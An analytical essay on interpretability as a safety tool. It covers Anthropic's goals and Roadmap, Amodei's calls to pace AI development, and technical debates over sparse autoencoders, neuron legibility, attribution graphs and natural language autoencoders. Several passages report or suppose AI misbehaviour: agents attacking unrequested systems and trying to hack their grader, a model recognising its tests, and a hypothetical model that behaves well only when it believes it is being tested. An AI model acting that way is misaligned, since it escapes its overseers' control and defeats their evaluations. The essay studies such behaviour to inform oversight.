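To make the goal checkable, independent testers could plant several serious kinds of problem in copies of a current frontier model and mix these with clean copies. One team would investigate with white-box methods and another with only black-box methods. Anthropic would meet the goal if the white-box team found more than half of the problems of each kind, wrongly flagged few clean copies and clearly outperformed the other team. These thresholds are one choice among many, but the 2025 essay sets none, so Anthropic could declare the goal met, or critics could declare it missed, on fairly weak evidence.

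### One defence among four

*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's January 2026 essay, discussed the purpose of interpretability again but set no date for achieving it. The section on dangerous AI behaviour did include a dated goal for training. Amodei thought it feasible during 2026 to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution, the document that describes the values and character Anthropic wants it to have. Amodei's forecast for powerful AI had hardly changed, and Amodei still thought it could be as little as one or two years away.

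The four defences in this essay are, in order, training, interpretability, monitoring models in use, and coordination across industry and society, including legislation. Amodei wants developers to pursue safety in "several different, independent ways" and calls looking inside the model one of them.

Amodei still claims that interpretability offers something the other defences can't, because researchers who understand how a model works could in principle deduce what it would do in situations they are unable to test. A watch may tick normally when it is about to break down, but someone who opens it can see the mechanical weakness. The need for this was growing, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had identified some of its pre-release tests as tests. By then Anthropic had also begun to use interpretability in audits of new models before release.

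Amodei was more pessimistic about slowing down than in 2025. He called stopping the technology, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". At most, a slight moderation seemed possible to him, with export controls again providing the time.

### What the Roadmap promised

In February 2026 Anthropic made a commitment on interpretability with a date attached, in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company's public list of safety goals. The full wording is now in *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of goals it has completed, changed or dropped.

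By 1 October 2026, Anthropic would carry out systematic alignment assessments of models' behavior and tendencies, using interpretability alongside other techniques. It would aim for interpretability to provide "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It would also test its methods on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

This is a much smaller promise than the 2027 goal, which requires tools that catch most of what is wrong. Here, a few findings that the behavioural tests had missed could count as meaningful signal. Even so, Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in the interpretability parts, compared with high confidence in the rest. It warned that there might not be enough time before release to apply interpretability techniques to a new frontier model.

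On 19 October Anthropic retired the goal. It said interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, and that all its recent system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) include interpretability evidence. It had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic said it would spend more time considering which alignment goals are most effective. It gave no figure or example to show whether interpretability had added anything to the behavioural tests, and it set no new goal for interpretability.

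Retiring the goal is weak evidence of failure, because much of what it called for had become routine. But the Roadmap now contains no target that would show whether the tools are improving, and it doesn't mention the 2027 detection goal in its current targets or its log of changes. Anthropic still considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers. It expects to have systematic alignment audits in place by then, although the Roadmap no longer includes the goal that covered them.

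### Slowing AI instead

By the autumn of 2026, Amodei was trying to change the pace of the AI development that interpretability has to keep up with. Amodei's proposals on regulation had already become stronger. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, argued that transparency rules were no longer enough and called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a government power to block dangerous models. The tests would cover four risks, including loss of control over AI systems, but Amodei's outline does not require testers to look inside a model.

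In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then called on developers to slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Eight months earlier he had described substantial slowing as untenable. He changed his view partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading them.

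In 2025, Amodei expected that the evidence needed to make a slowdown possible would most likely come from interpretability. However, the agents' actions revealed the incident that helped change his mind. This counts somewhat against the earlier view that developers need to see inside a model to catch it misbehaving, though these agents made little effort to hide their misbehavior.

Amodei hoped to gain an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which he thought could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if developers used the time well. In 2025 he had wanted a lead of one or two years mainly to put interpretability on a more solid footing. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) lists the four areas that Amodei now expected to benefit: operational excellence (such as monitoring models and isolating them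 from other systems), alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. Amodei again compared interpretability to a brain scan, this time an fMRI.

In his follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still treats interpretability as one of the things that make AI safer. He writes that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, "how well we can look inside it", and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The essay proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the frontier. Auditors and evaluators could use interpretability, but none of the principles is about it.

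As a first step toward slowing down, Anthropic has offered not to use a new model that advances the frontier for research that improves the capabilities of future models until 14 days after training it. The wait is short and restricts only this use of the model. Amodei calls it a "first small step" and an experiment. Häggström (2026) quotes the offer with dismay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

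Eli Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that even the full year or two would be enough. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, even allowing for the possibility that AI will speed up safety research. Amodei's 2025 forecast somewhat supports this view. If a mature scan was five to ten years away in April 2025, it is still more than three years away in late 2026, unless the research has gone faster than Amodei expected.

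### How dependent the plan ever was

In the 2025 essay, Amodei said scans would likely become a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed its most capable models. This was the closest Anthropic came to making deployment depend on interpretability, but Amodei set no standard that a model would have to meet and added that interpretability was not the only way to reduce risk.

The Roadmap goal was weaker still. Anthropic committed to assessing any significantly more capable model before public release, and to using interpretability in its assessments. But it warned that the interpretability work might take longer than the time before release, which implies that it could release a model before finishing that work. The company's rules also let it use a new model internally for a while before completing the assessment.

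Anthropic's arguments imply a greater dependence on interpretability than its commitments do. The company wrote in 2023 that, without interpretability, it is nearly impossible to distinguish a safe model from one that is pretending to be safe. If that is right, behavioural testing alone cannot show that a model is safe, even if the model passes every test. Anyone who believes this and releases such a model without a trustworthy reading of its internals is accepting a risk they have no good way to measure.

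Anthropic could reply that its models have not reached the point where this matters. In the Roadmap, Anthropic maintains that its current assessment and monitoring methods are enough to show that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models is very low, though not negligible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly reads Amodei's latest position as a belief that operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz thinks this largely works for today's systems but considers Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

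Judging by these texts, interpretability has been one layer of Anthropic's plan, and the company's leaders expected it to become necessary as models grew more capable. It may already be closer to necessary than the commitments suggest. The assessments behind the claim of very low risk now include interpretability, and the Roadmap does not indicate whether Anthropic would still make that claim without it.

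## Whether neural networks are made of parts people can understand

Looking inside a model can justify releasing it only if its computation breaks down into parts that people can understand. Researchers disagree about whether it does, and those who think so disagree about what the parts are. People who build sparse autoencoders think a network consists of overlapping features that become legible once separated. A rival view, which attracted a lot of attention in the autumn of 2026, is that networks are already legible neuron by neuron. Sceptics think that much of what a network computes has no description short enough for a person to grasp, whichever units researchers choose.

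This disagreement matters to developers who depend on interpretability because it affects what auditors can check. Auditors can study the model itself if its neurons are legible, but if the network is tangled they have to study an approximation, which could leave out a dangerous goal. If the sceptics are right, auditors may still find particular warning signs, but they can't go through the whole network and rule out danger.

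### What sparse autoencoders recover and what they leave out

Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find a very large number of nameable features in commercial models. Soon after Anthropic published its dictionary of features for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens of text, according to DeepScience's *Mechanistic Interpretability 2026*. The agreement between these two differently built models is fairly weak evidence that the method captures something real, because both companies trained their dictionaries towards nearly the same objective, though DeepScience takes it as a good sign. *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a commentary from the time, recounts that Anthropic also compared its features with single neurons and found the neurons harder to interpret.

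The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every borough of London, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Claude must have represented the other boroughs somehow, and someone who studied only the dictionary would have missed them.

Reconstruction error measures how much a dictionary misses overall. Researchers run the model up to some layer, replace the activation x with the autoencoder's version x̂, run the remaining layers, and measure how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If x̂ contained everything the later layers use, the loss would not change.

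How bad an increase in loss looks depends heavily on the scale used to report it. Papers in 2024 often reported the "loss recovered", which compares the damage from x̂ with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.2 with x̂, and reaches 12 with zeros. The autoencoder has then recovered (12 − 2.2)/(12 − 2.0), or 98%, of the loss. The percentage is so high mainly because replacing a layer's output with zeros makes the model nearly useless.

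A comparison with training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, looks much worse. As developers spend more compute C, the loss falls slowly, roughly along the curve

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

where E is a floor that no amount of training gets below, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to a family of models. Write R for the distance between a model's loss and the floor. If inserting x̂ raises the loss by Δ, the damaged model predicts as well as an intact model trained with a fraction

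C′/C = (R / (R + Δ))^(1/b)

of the compute. The table applies this formula to an invented model with a loss of 2.0, a floor of 1.7 and b = 0.15.

| Loss after the replacement | Increase in loss | Loss recovered | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.058 | 2.9% | 99.4% | 31% |
| 2.1 | 5% | 99% | 15% |
| 2.2 | 10% | 98% | 3% |

A small increase in loss is equivalent to losing so much training compute because the model is already near the lowest achievable loss, where each further improvement takes a lot of training. In a weak model with a loss of 4.5, the same increase of 0.2 would be equivalent to losing about 37% of the compute instead of 97%.

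By this measure, the autoencoders of 2024 performed badly. Lucius Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders then available usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. That estimate was for one autoencoder at one layer, and tracing circuits requires several at once. Inserting OpenAI's autoencoder into GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. Sharkey and colleagues cite this figure among the limits of the method.

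Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI study, basically agreed with Bushnaq and called loss recovered misleadingly generous. Gao also wanted researchers to track whether they can state exactly when each feature activates. Neel Nanda thought Bushnaq was right too, but said finding the correct curve for a model is hard, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway. Arthur Conmy objected that the compute figure takes a lot of resources to obtain, since it requires the losses of smaller models. He added that replacing the output of an attention step barely affects the loss, while replacing the running total affects it most. At first he thought this made the compute figure hard to compare across places in a network, but withdrew that point after Gao replied.

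These estimates are more than two years old and apply to the dictionaries of that time. They also don't show which information is missing, because two models with the same loss can fail at different things. The missing information could be minor detail about rare words, or it could be the model's most advanced abilities, which are largely what separate it from a model trained with a tenth of the compute. If a poor reconstruction drops those abilities first, an auditor can't see what they most need to see.

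Even the features a dictionary does contain can mislead, because sparsity is only a proxy for interpretability, as Sharkey and colleagues stress. Suppose a network represents "begins with E" by the direction (1, 0) and "elephant" by (0, 1). On the word "elephant" both are present, so the activation is (1, 1). With these two features in the dictionary, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the "elephant" feature instead points along (1, 1), it can reproduce the activation alone, and the penalty falls to √2λ (about 1.41λ). Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "begins with E" feature is inactive on "elephant", even though the word begins with E. Researchers call this feature absorption. A feature labelled "lying" could likewise fail to activate on some lies, and an auditor who trusted the label would mistake those lies for honesty.

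*Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on the Stanford website, notes that sparse autoencoders have also lost to simple baselines on AxBench, a comparison of interpretability methods.

### The case that networks are already legible

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers never needed to untangle networks. Earlier, at OpenAI, he helped produce the evidence that convinced the field that networks were tangled, and he now thinks that he and most others misread it.

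Part of that evidence was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now attributes this to a V shape they share, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). He has also reinterpreted a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read, but Cammarata says that no later neuron reads the combination, and he knows of no other published example. A feature stored in superposition, like the three arrows in two neurons, is useful only if something later recovers it, so if nothing does, there is little reason to say that the network stored a car in its dog neurons.

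The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made the problem look worse. He retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and this experiment is the most informative because it could have supported superposition. If networks overlap features because they have too few neurons, smaller networks should have more neurons that respond to arbitrary mixtures of features. Instead, neurons in his small networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger networks had several neurons for particular kinds. However, these are image classifiers,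 which have to distinguish a limited number of objects. A language model has to represent far more things, most of them rare, and rarity led the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues to overlap their features.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to detect something related to what it already detects, and then something related to that. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw this neuron only at the end of training would probably call it polysemantic. If neurons develop this way, an auditor who knows one feature a neuron detects should find the others among related features. The auditor couldn't infer the others from the first if the network packed features together arbitrarily.

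To extend the argument to language models, Cammarata audited Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. Each of its neurons multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. By his preliminary estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He says he found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

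Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide and says he kept it in the essay because early readers felt lost without a number. The figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. A neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Tools can also wrongly suggest that a neuron has several unrelated jobs. One did so for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

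Hindsight could also inflate the 90% figure. Once people know that a neuron responds to cats and cars, they can easily think of something the two share. An audit could check for this by mixing in fake neurons, each made by combining the activating texts of two unrelated real ones. If judges found a single function for 60% of the fakes, the 90% for real neurons would be much weaker evidence that each has a single function.

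### Goodfire's tests of single neurons

A month later, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made the claim more testable in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons ("experts"). They reasoned that neurons would be poor units of analysis if their influence were spread over many weak activations, if each neuron had many unrelated roles, or if nobody could describe neurons well enough to predict when they fire.

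To test how widely influence was spread, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons each time the model ran. The loss rose by 2.9%, which they consider modest. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. The damage looks larger when converted to compute. In the invented model above, a 2.9% increase in loss is equivalent to losing more than two thirds of the training compute. The true figure for Qwen could be quite different, but the weak activations may matter more than they appear to from the rise in loss alone.

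To study the neurons' roles, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They then sorted its activations into "modes", groups that do the same thing for the network. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, a milder position than the title of Cammarata's essay.

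They had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions, and gave these to a judge model for three tests:

- **Detection.** The judge predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted strong activations token by token. Putting its predictions in place of the neuron repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
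- **Writing new text.** The descriptions were good enough for writing text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The writing test is the most impressive, since a wrong description would be unlikely to produce a record activation. But it only shows that the description captures what activates the neuron most, and the neuron may have other roles. The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text is easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron fires in 1 of every 1,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would flag 95 correctly and 4,995 wrongly. An auditor who used such a description to search ordinary traffic would spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

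### Goodfire's interest, its critics and its support

Goodfire sells interpretability products, including probes that add almost no delay and filters that check a model's output token by token, its staff told the technology podcast Latent Space. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Goodfire gains if customers and potential acquirers believe that people can understand neural networks. This incentive is not evidence against its results, but it makes confirmation by others more valuable.

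Some confirmation came from the Anthropic Fellows Program. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's running total. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" in response to two unrelated subjects, a password cracker called John the Ripper and the writer of the Gospel of John. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In their *Part 2* (2026), neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did.

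Because Goodfire's pruning result came from only one model, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the increase in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose about sixfold between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models tested, and 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite family.

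inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% flatters the model Goodfire tested. One expert in that model is active for every token, and Goodfire left it alone. Counting its neurons, the pruned model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. A more efficient choice of neurons would bring this down to 12% for the same loss, which is still quite sparse.

The router may also account for some of the tidiness. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons' strongest activations fell on only a few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens the router had sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent tidiness therefore came from sorting the tokens first. Goodfire's model may not share this problem, because a token's identity has much less influence on which expert receives it in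 that model.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different doubt, about the texts used in such experiments. Safety researchers mainly want to know what a model will do in situations nobody anticipated. A description that works on familiar documents may fail on gibberish, on prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules, or on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. testingthewaters asks to see the methods tried on all of these.

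Prominent researchers also thought readers were making too much of the essay. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

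Even if Cammarata is entirely right about neurons, superposition remains in the running total to which all the neurons add their outputs. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, but its running total has only about 5,400 numbers per token. A list of 5,400 numbers has room for at most 5,400 directions at right angles to one another, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap. Clean neurons would give researchers a better place to look, but most existing tools, including probes and many sparse autoencoders, read the running total, where the outputs would still overlap.

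### The argument from complexity

Sceptics think that changing the units will not help. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain. They say the behaviour of such systems emerges from a huge number of interactions, many of them weak, so explaining it by a few simple mechanisms leaves out too much. A leading model can take up around a terabyte, and they doubt that anyone could reduce that to an explanation of the model's behaviour that a person can grasp. They also point out that one promising interpretability method after another has disappointed.

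They recommend studying networks from the top down, as a meteorologist studies storms without following molecules. They prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty and uses them to monitor or steer the model. This is a white-box method, so their argument is against ambitious interpretability, and a developer could accept it and still read activations for warning signs.

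A network's size prevents people from understanding it only if its contents can't be separated into parts that make sense by themselves. A terabyte of plain text is about a million books, which nobody could read, but people use libraries that large because each book makes sense by itself and a catalogue shows where it is. If every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had two poles and each pole needed a 15-word description, the full list would run to about 40 million words, or 400 long books. That is too much for one person but not for a team of AI agents.

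The point about weak interactions is harder to answer. Goodfire's pruning result is some evidence against it, because a model that relied on countless small influences would have collapsed when the researchers removed 92% of them. But the loss still rose, and when loss is near its minimum, even a small increase can reflect a large drop in ability. How far Hendrycks and Hiscott are right may depend on what the model can no longer do once researchers remove the weak activations.

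Some of what networks learn may also be hard to put into words, even where people can learn it. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who wanted chess grandmasters to learn concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. Kim gave them board positions to solve instead of verbal explanations. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested they partly understood the ideas, though it was hard to tell how completely. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can't understand, but hopes that tools, perhaps built on AI, could break those solutions into manageable pieces. A grandmaster's improved intuition is real knowledge, but it would be of limited use in a safety case, where one person has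 to state the evidence and another has to be able to check it.

People who work on interpretability have their own doubts about its foundations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, in which Sharkey and colleagues survey the field, identifies several conceptual gaps:

- **No agreed definition of a feature.** Without one, researchers can check whether a dictionary is sparse and accurate, but not whether it contains the network's real parts.
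- **Features may not all be single directions.** Some models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. A method that looks for single directions may break the circle into pieces and lose the order of the days.
- **Relations between features go unexplained.** Similar features tend to lie close together, and a list of separate labels leaves this structure out.
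- **Activations are not mechanisms.** A dictionary shows what is present at a layer. It doesn't explain how the weights produced it or what they do with it next.

Because of these gaps, when a method fails, researchers often can't tell whether the network has no understandable parts or whether they were looking for the wrong kind. The gaps don't show that understanding is impossible. Neurons that people can understand would help with the first gap, because researchers don't have to decide where a neuron begins and ends, but the last gap would remain.

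### From legible neurons to an understood network

Research from 2026 makes it more likely that neural networks have parts people can understand. A safety plan also requires understanding how those parts combine, because the behaviour that worries auditors can come from the combination.

Suppose a model warns programmers about security flaws only when it believes someone is testing it. One neuron has the value t, which is 1 when the situation looks like a test and 0 otherwise. A second has the value f, which is 1 when the code contains a flaw. A third neuron makes the model write a warning, and its value is

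w = ReLU(t + f − 1)

which is 1 if t and f are both 1, and 0 in every other case. All three neurons are clean, with one job each. Now suppose that every text the researchers use looks like a test. Then t is always 1, w always equals f, and they label the third neuron "warns about security flaws". The label is correct for every text they tried. It leaves out the condition that makes the model dangerous, and no neuron in the network stands for deceit.

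Researchers could discover the third neuron's dependence on t by tracing its inputs, as Tigges and colleagues do for real neurons. They would have to examine connections as well as neurons, and the 286,000 neurons in use for a single token form about 41 billion possible pairs. Most pairs hardly affect each other, so the real task is much smaller, but a complete set of neuron labels doesn't show which pairs matter.

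Neurons also make up only one of the two steps in each layer of a model. The other step, attention, determines which information reaches which token, so it can affect whether a representation that researchers can read has any effect. For instance, Zahedi and colleagues could read Texas at two places in the Dallas sentence, but changing it produced a new capital reliably at only one of them.

It is also unclear how to group neurons into larger units. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, which is encouraging, but researchers still have to decide where the mechanism for one fact ends and the next begins. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that the field has no clear account of what a circuit is, and that the deepest source of confusion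 is how to draw boundaries, which researchers tend to treat as an implementation detail.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right because Cammarata counts neurons whose main function people can name, while Hilton judges how much of the model's inner workings people can explain. A fair test of whether people can explain those workings would be to predict, from the neurons and their connections alone, what a model will do with an unfamiliar input. As testingthewaters suggests, the prediction should be better than one made by just reading the prompt.

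## How much of a frontier model can be read

Developers who make deployment depend on interpretability must be able to read enough of a frontier model to judge it, at a cost they can bear. In 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those numbers, researchers had found roughly

30 million ÷ 1 billion = 3%

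of the concepts, or less if the model contained more than a billion.

### Why a feature count measures coverage poorly

Researchers decide how many features a dictionary will have before they train it, so OpenAI's choice of 16 million for GPT-4, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, doesn't mean that GPT-4 has half as many concepts as Claude. A larger dictionary may just divide the same concepts more finely. For *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's researchers chose twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found features that were active on some of them but none that was active on all twelve. Features also tended to be narrower in larger dictionaries. Thirty million features may therefore represent far fewer than 30 million concepts, and the figure of a billion is a guess.

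A count also gives a concept the model uses constantly the same weight as one it almost never uses. Suppose a model uses its nth most common concept in proportion to 1/n, which is roughly the pattern for words in a language. A dictionary of the 30 million most common concepts out of a billion would then account for

(ln(3 × 10⁷) + 0.58) / (ln(10⁹) + 0.58) ≈ 17.8 / 21.3 ≈ 84%

of all uses. The same dictionary covers 3% of the concepts and 84% of what the model does with them. Even the higher figure might not reassure an auditor, since a model would rarely use a concept such as tampering with its own safety tests, and the dictionary leaves out the rare concepts.

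Features are also only parts of a mechanism. Amodei wrote that researchers had found a few circuits by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions. Newer work mostly examines one answer or one activation at a time.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph, the method behind the Dallas example, traces how a model arrived at a single token. It relies on a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. In *Circuit Tracing*, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. These were all prompts where the original predicted the correct token, but without high confidence.

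The researchers therefore patch the copy for each prompt they study. They add whatever the copy gets wrong at each layer as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and they reuse the original's attention patterns. The patched copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Inside it, the influence of feature s on a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how strongly s is active and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. These influences add up to the total input of t. If a "Texas" feature receives 3 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and 0.5 from error nodes, its input is 4.5, and one ninth of that has no explanation.

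Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, which people have to group and label.

Lindsey and colleagues got no satisfying insight on roughly three quarters of their prompts, partly because their method takes attention patterns as given. For example, when asked to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose (B), 1945. The graph traced the choice to a feature that is active just after "(B)", but it couldn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because the model did that through attention.

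In another example, the researchers gave the model a scrambled-text request for password-stealing malware, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. People trying to trick a model often write unusual text on purpose, so graphs may fail on the prompts that safety testers most want to understand. Graphs also omit inactive features by default, so they can miss cases where a model gives an answer because something suppressed a feature that would have prevented it.

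Even a clear graph may not match the original model's mechanism. Predictions of how interventions would affect the model were reasonably accurate a few layers later, but much less accurate many layers later.

*Circuit Tracing* reports that understanding a graph takes considerable time and effort. Each graph explains one token, so if a researcher needed two hours per graph (an invented figure), explaining a 500-token answer would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. Graphs are therefore practical for investigating a few puzzling answers, but not for reading a model's ordinary output.

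### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several Claude models, including Opus 4.6, which was then at the frontier. An NLA consists of two further copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average of

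‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an NLA that does no better than always guessing the average activation.

Before training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. They trained both copies on these lists, which brought the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8 by rewarding the verbalizer for descriptions that allowed a close reconstruction.

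This objective does not reward true descriptions. Suppose the verbalizer writes "cat" whenever an activation represents a dog, and vice versa. The reconstructor can learn the same swap, and the pair will rebuild every activation perfectly from false descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. These results make a secret code in the wording unlikely, but the tests would not expose a consistent swap, because the French text would still describe a cat when the activation represents a dog.

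*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* reports a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers prepared one natural language autoencoder (NLA) with Claude's honest guesses and another with guesses Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second NLA's claims about the text were implausible. Training also made the first NLA less accurate, reducing its share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

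One likely reason is that even Claude's false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the activation depends heavily on that word. When the researchers trained an NLA only on the paragraph about the end of the text, it still explained 67% of the variance. A good score may therefore show little beyond the description's ability to identify the last word.

The descriptions from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 were much more accurate, despite a lower reconstruction score of 0.61. About 64% of its claims about the theme of a text were plausible, compared with 28% for claims about people or things and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes, and trust a claim more when it recurs at several nearby tokens. They developed these practices by comparing claims with the model's input text, but nobody can check claims about the model's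 private reasoning that way.

The verbalizer is itself a capable language model, so it could guess information that the activation doesn't contain. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) ask whether such descriptions carry information from inside the model in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Anthropic's main accuracy tests can't settle this, because a model that read only the original text would probably do well on them too.

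Interventions give better evidence. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers edited the NLA's description so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The description must have captured something the model was using, at least here. But the behaviour was fragile and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

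Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Using one to read activations is the larger obstacle, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer therefore means generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also rules out large-scale monitoring during training.

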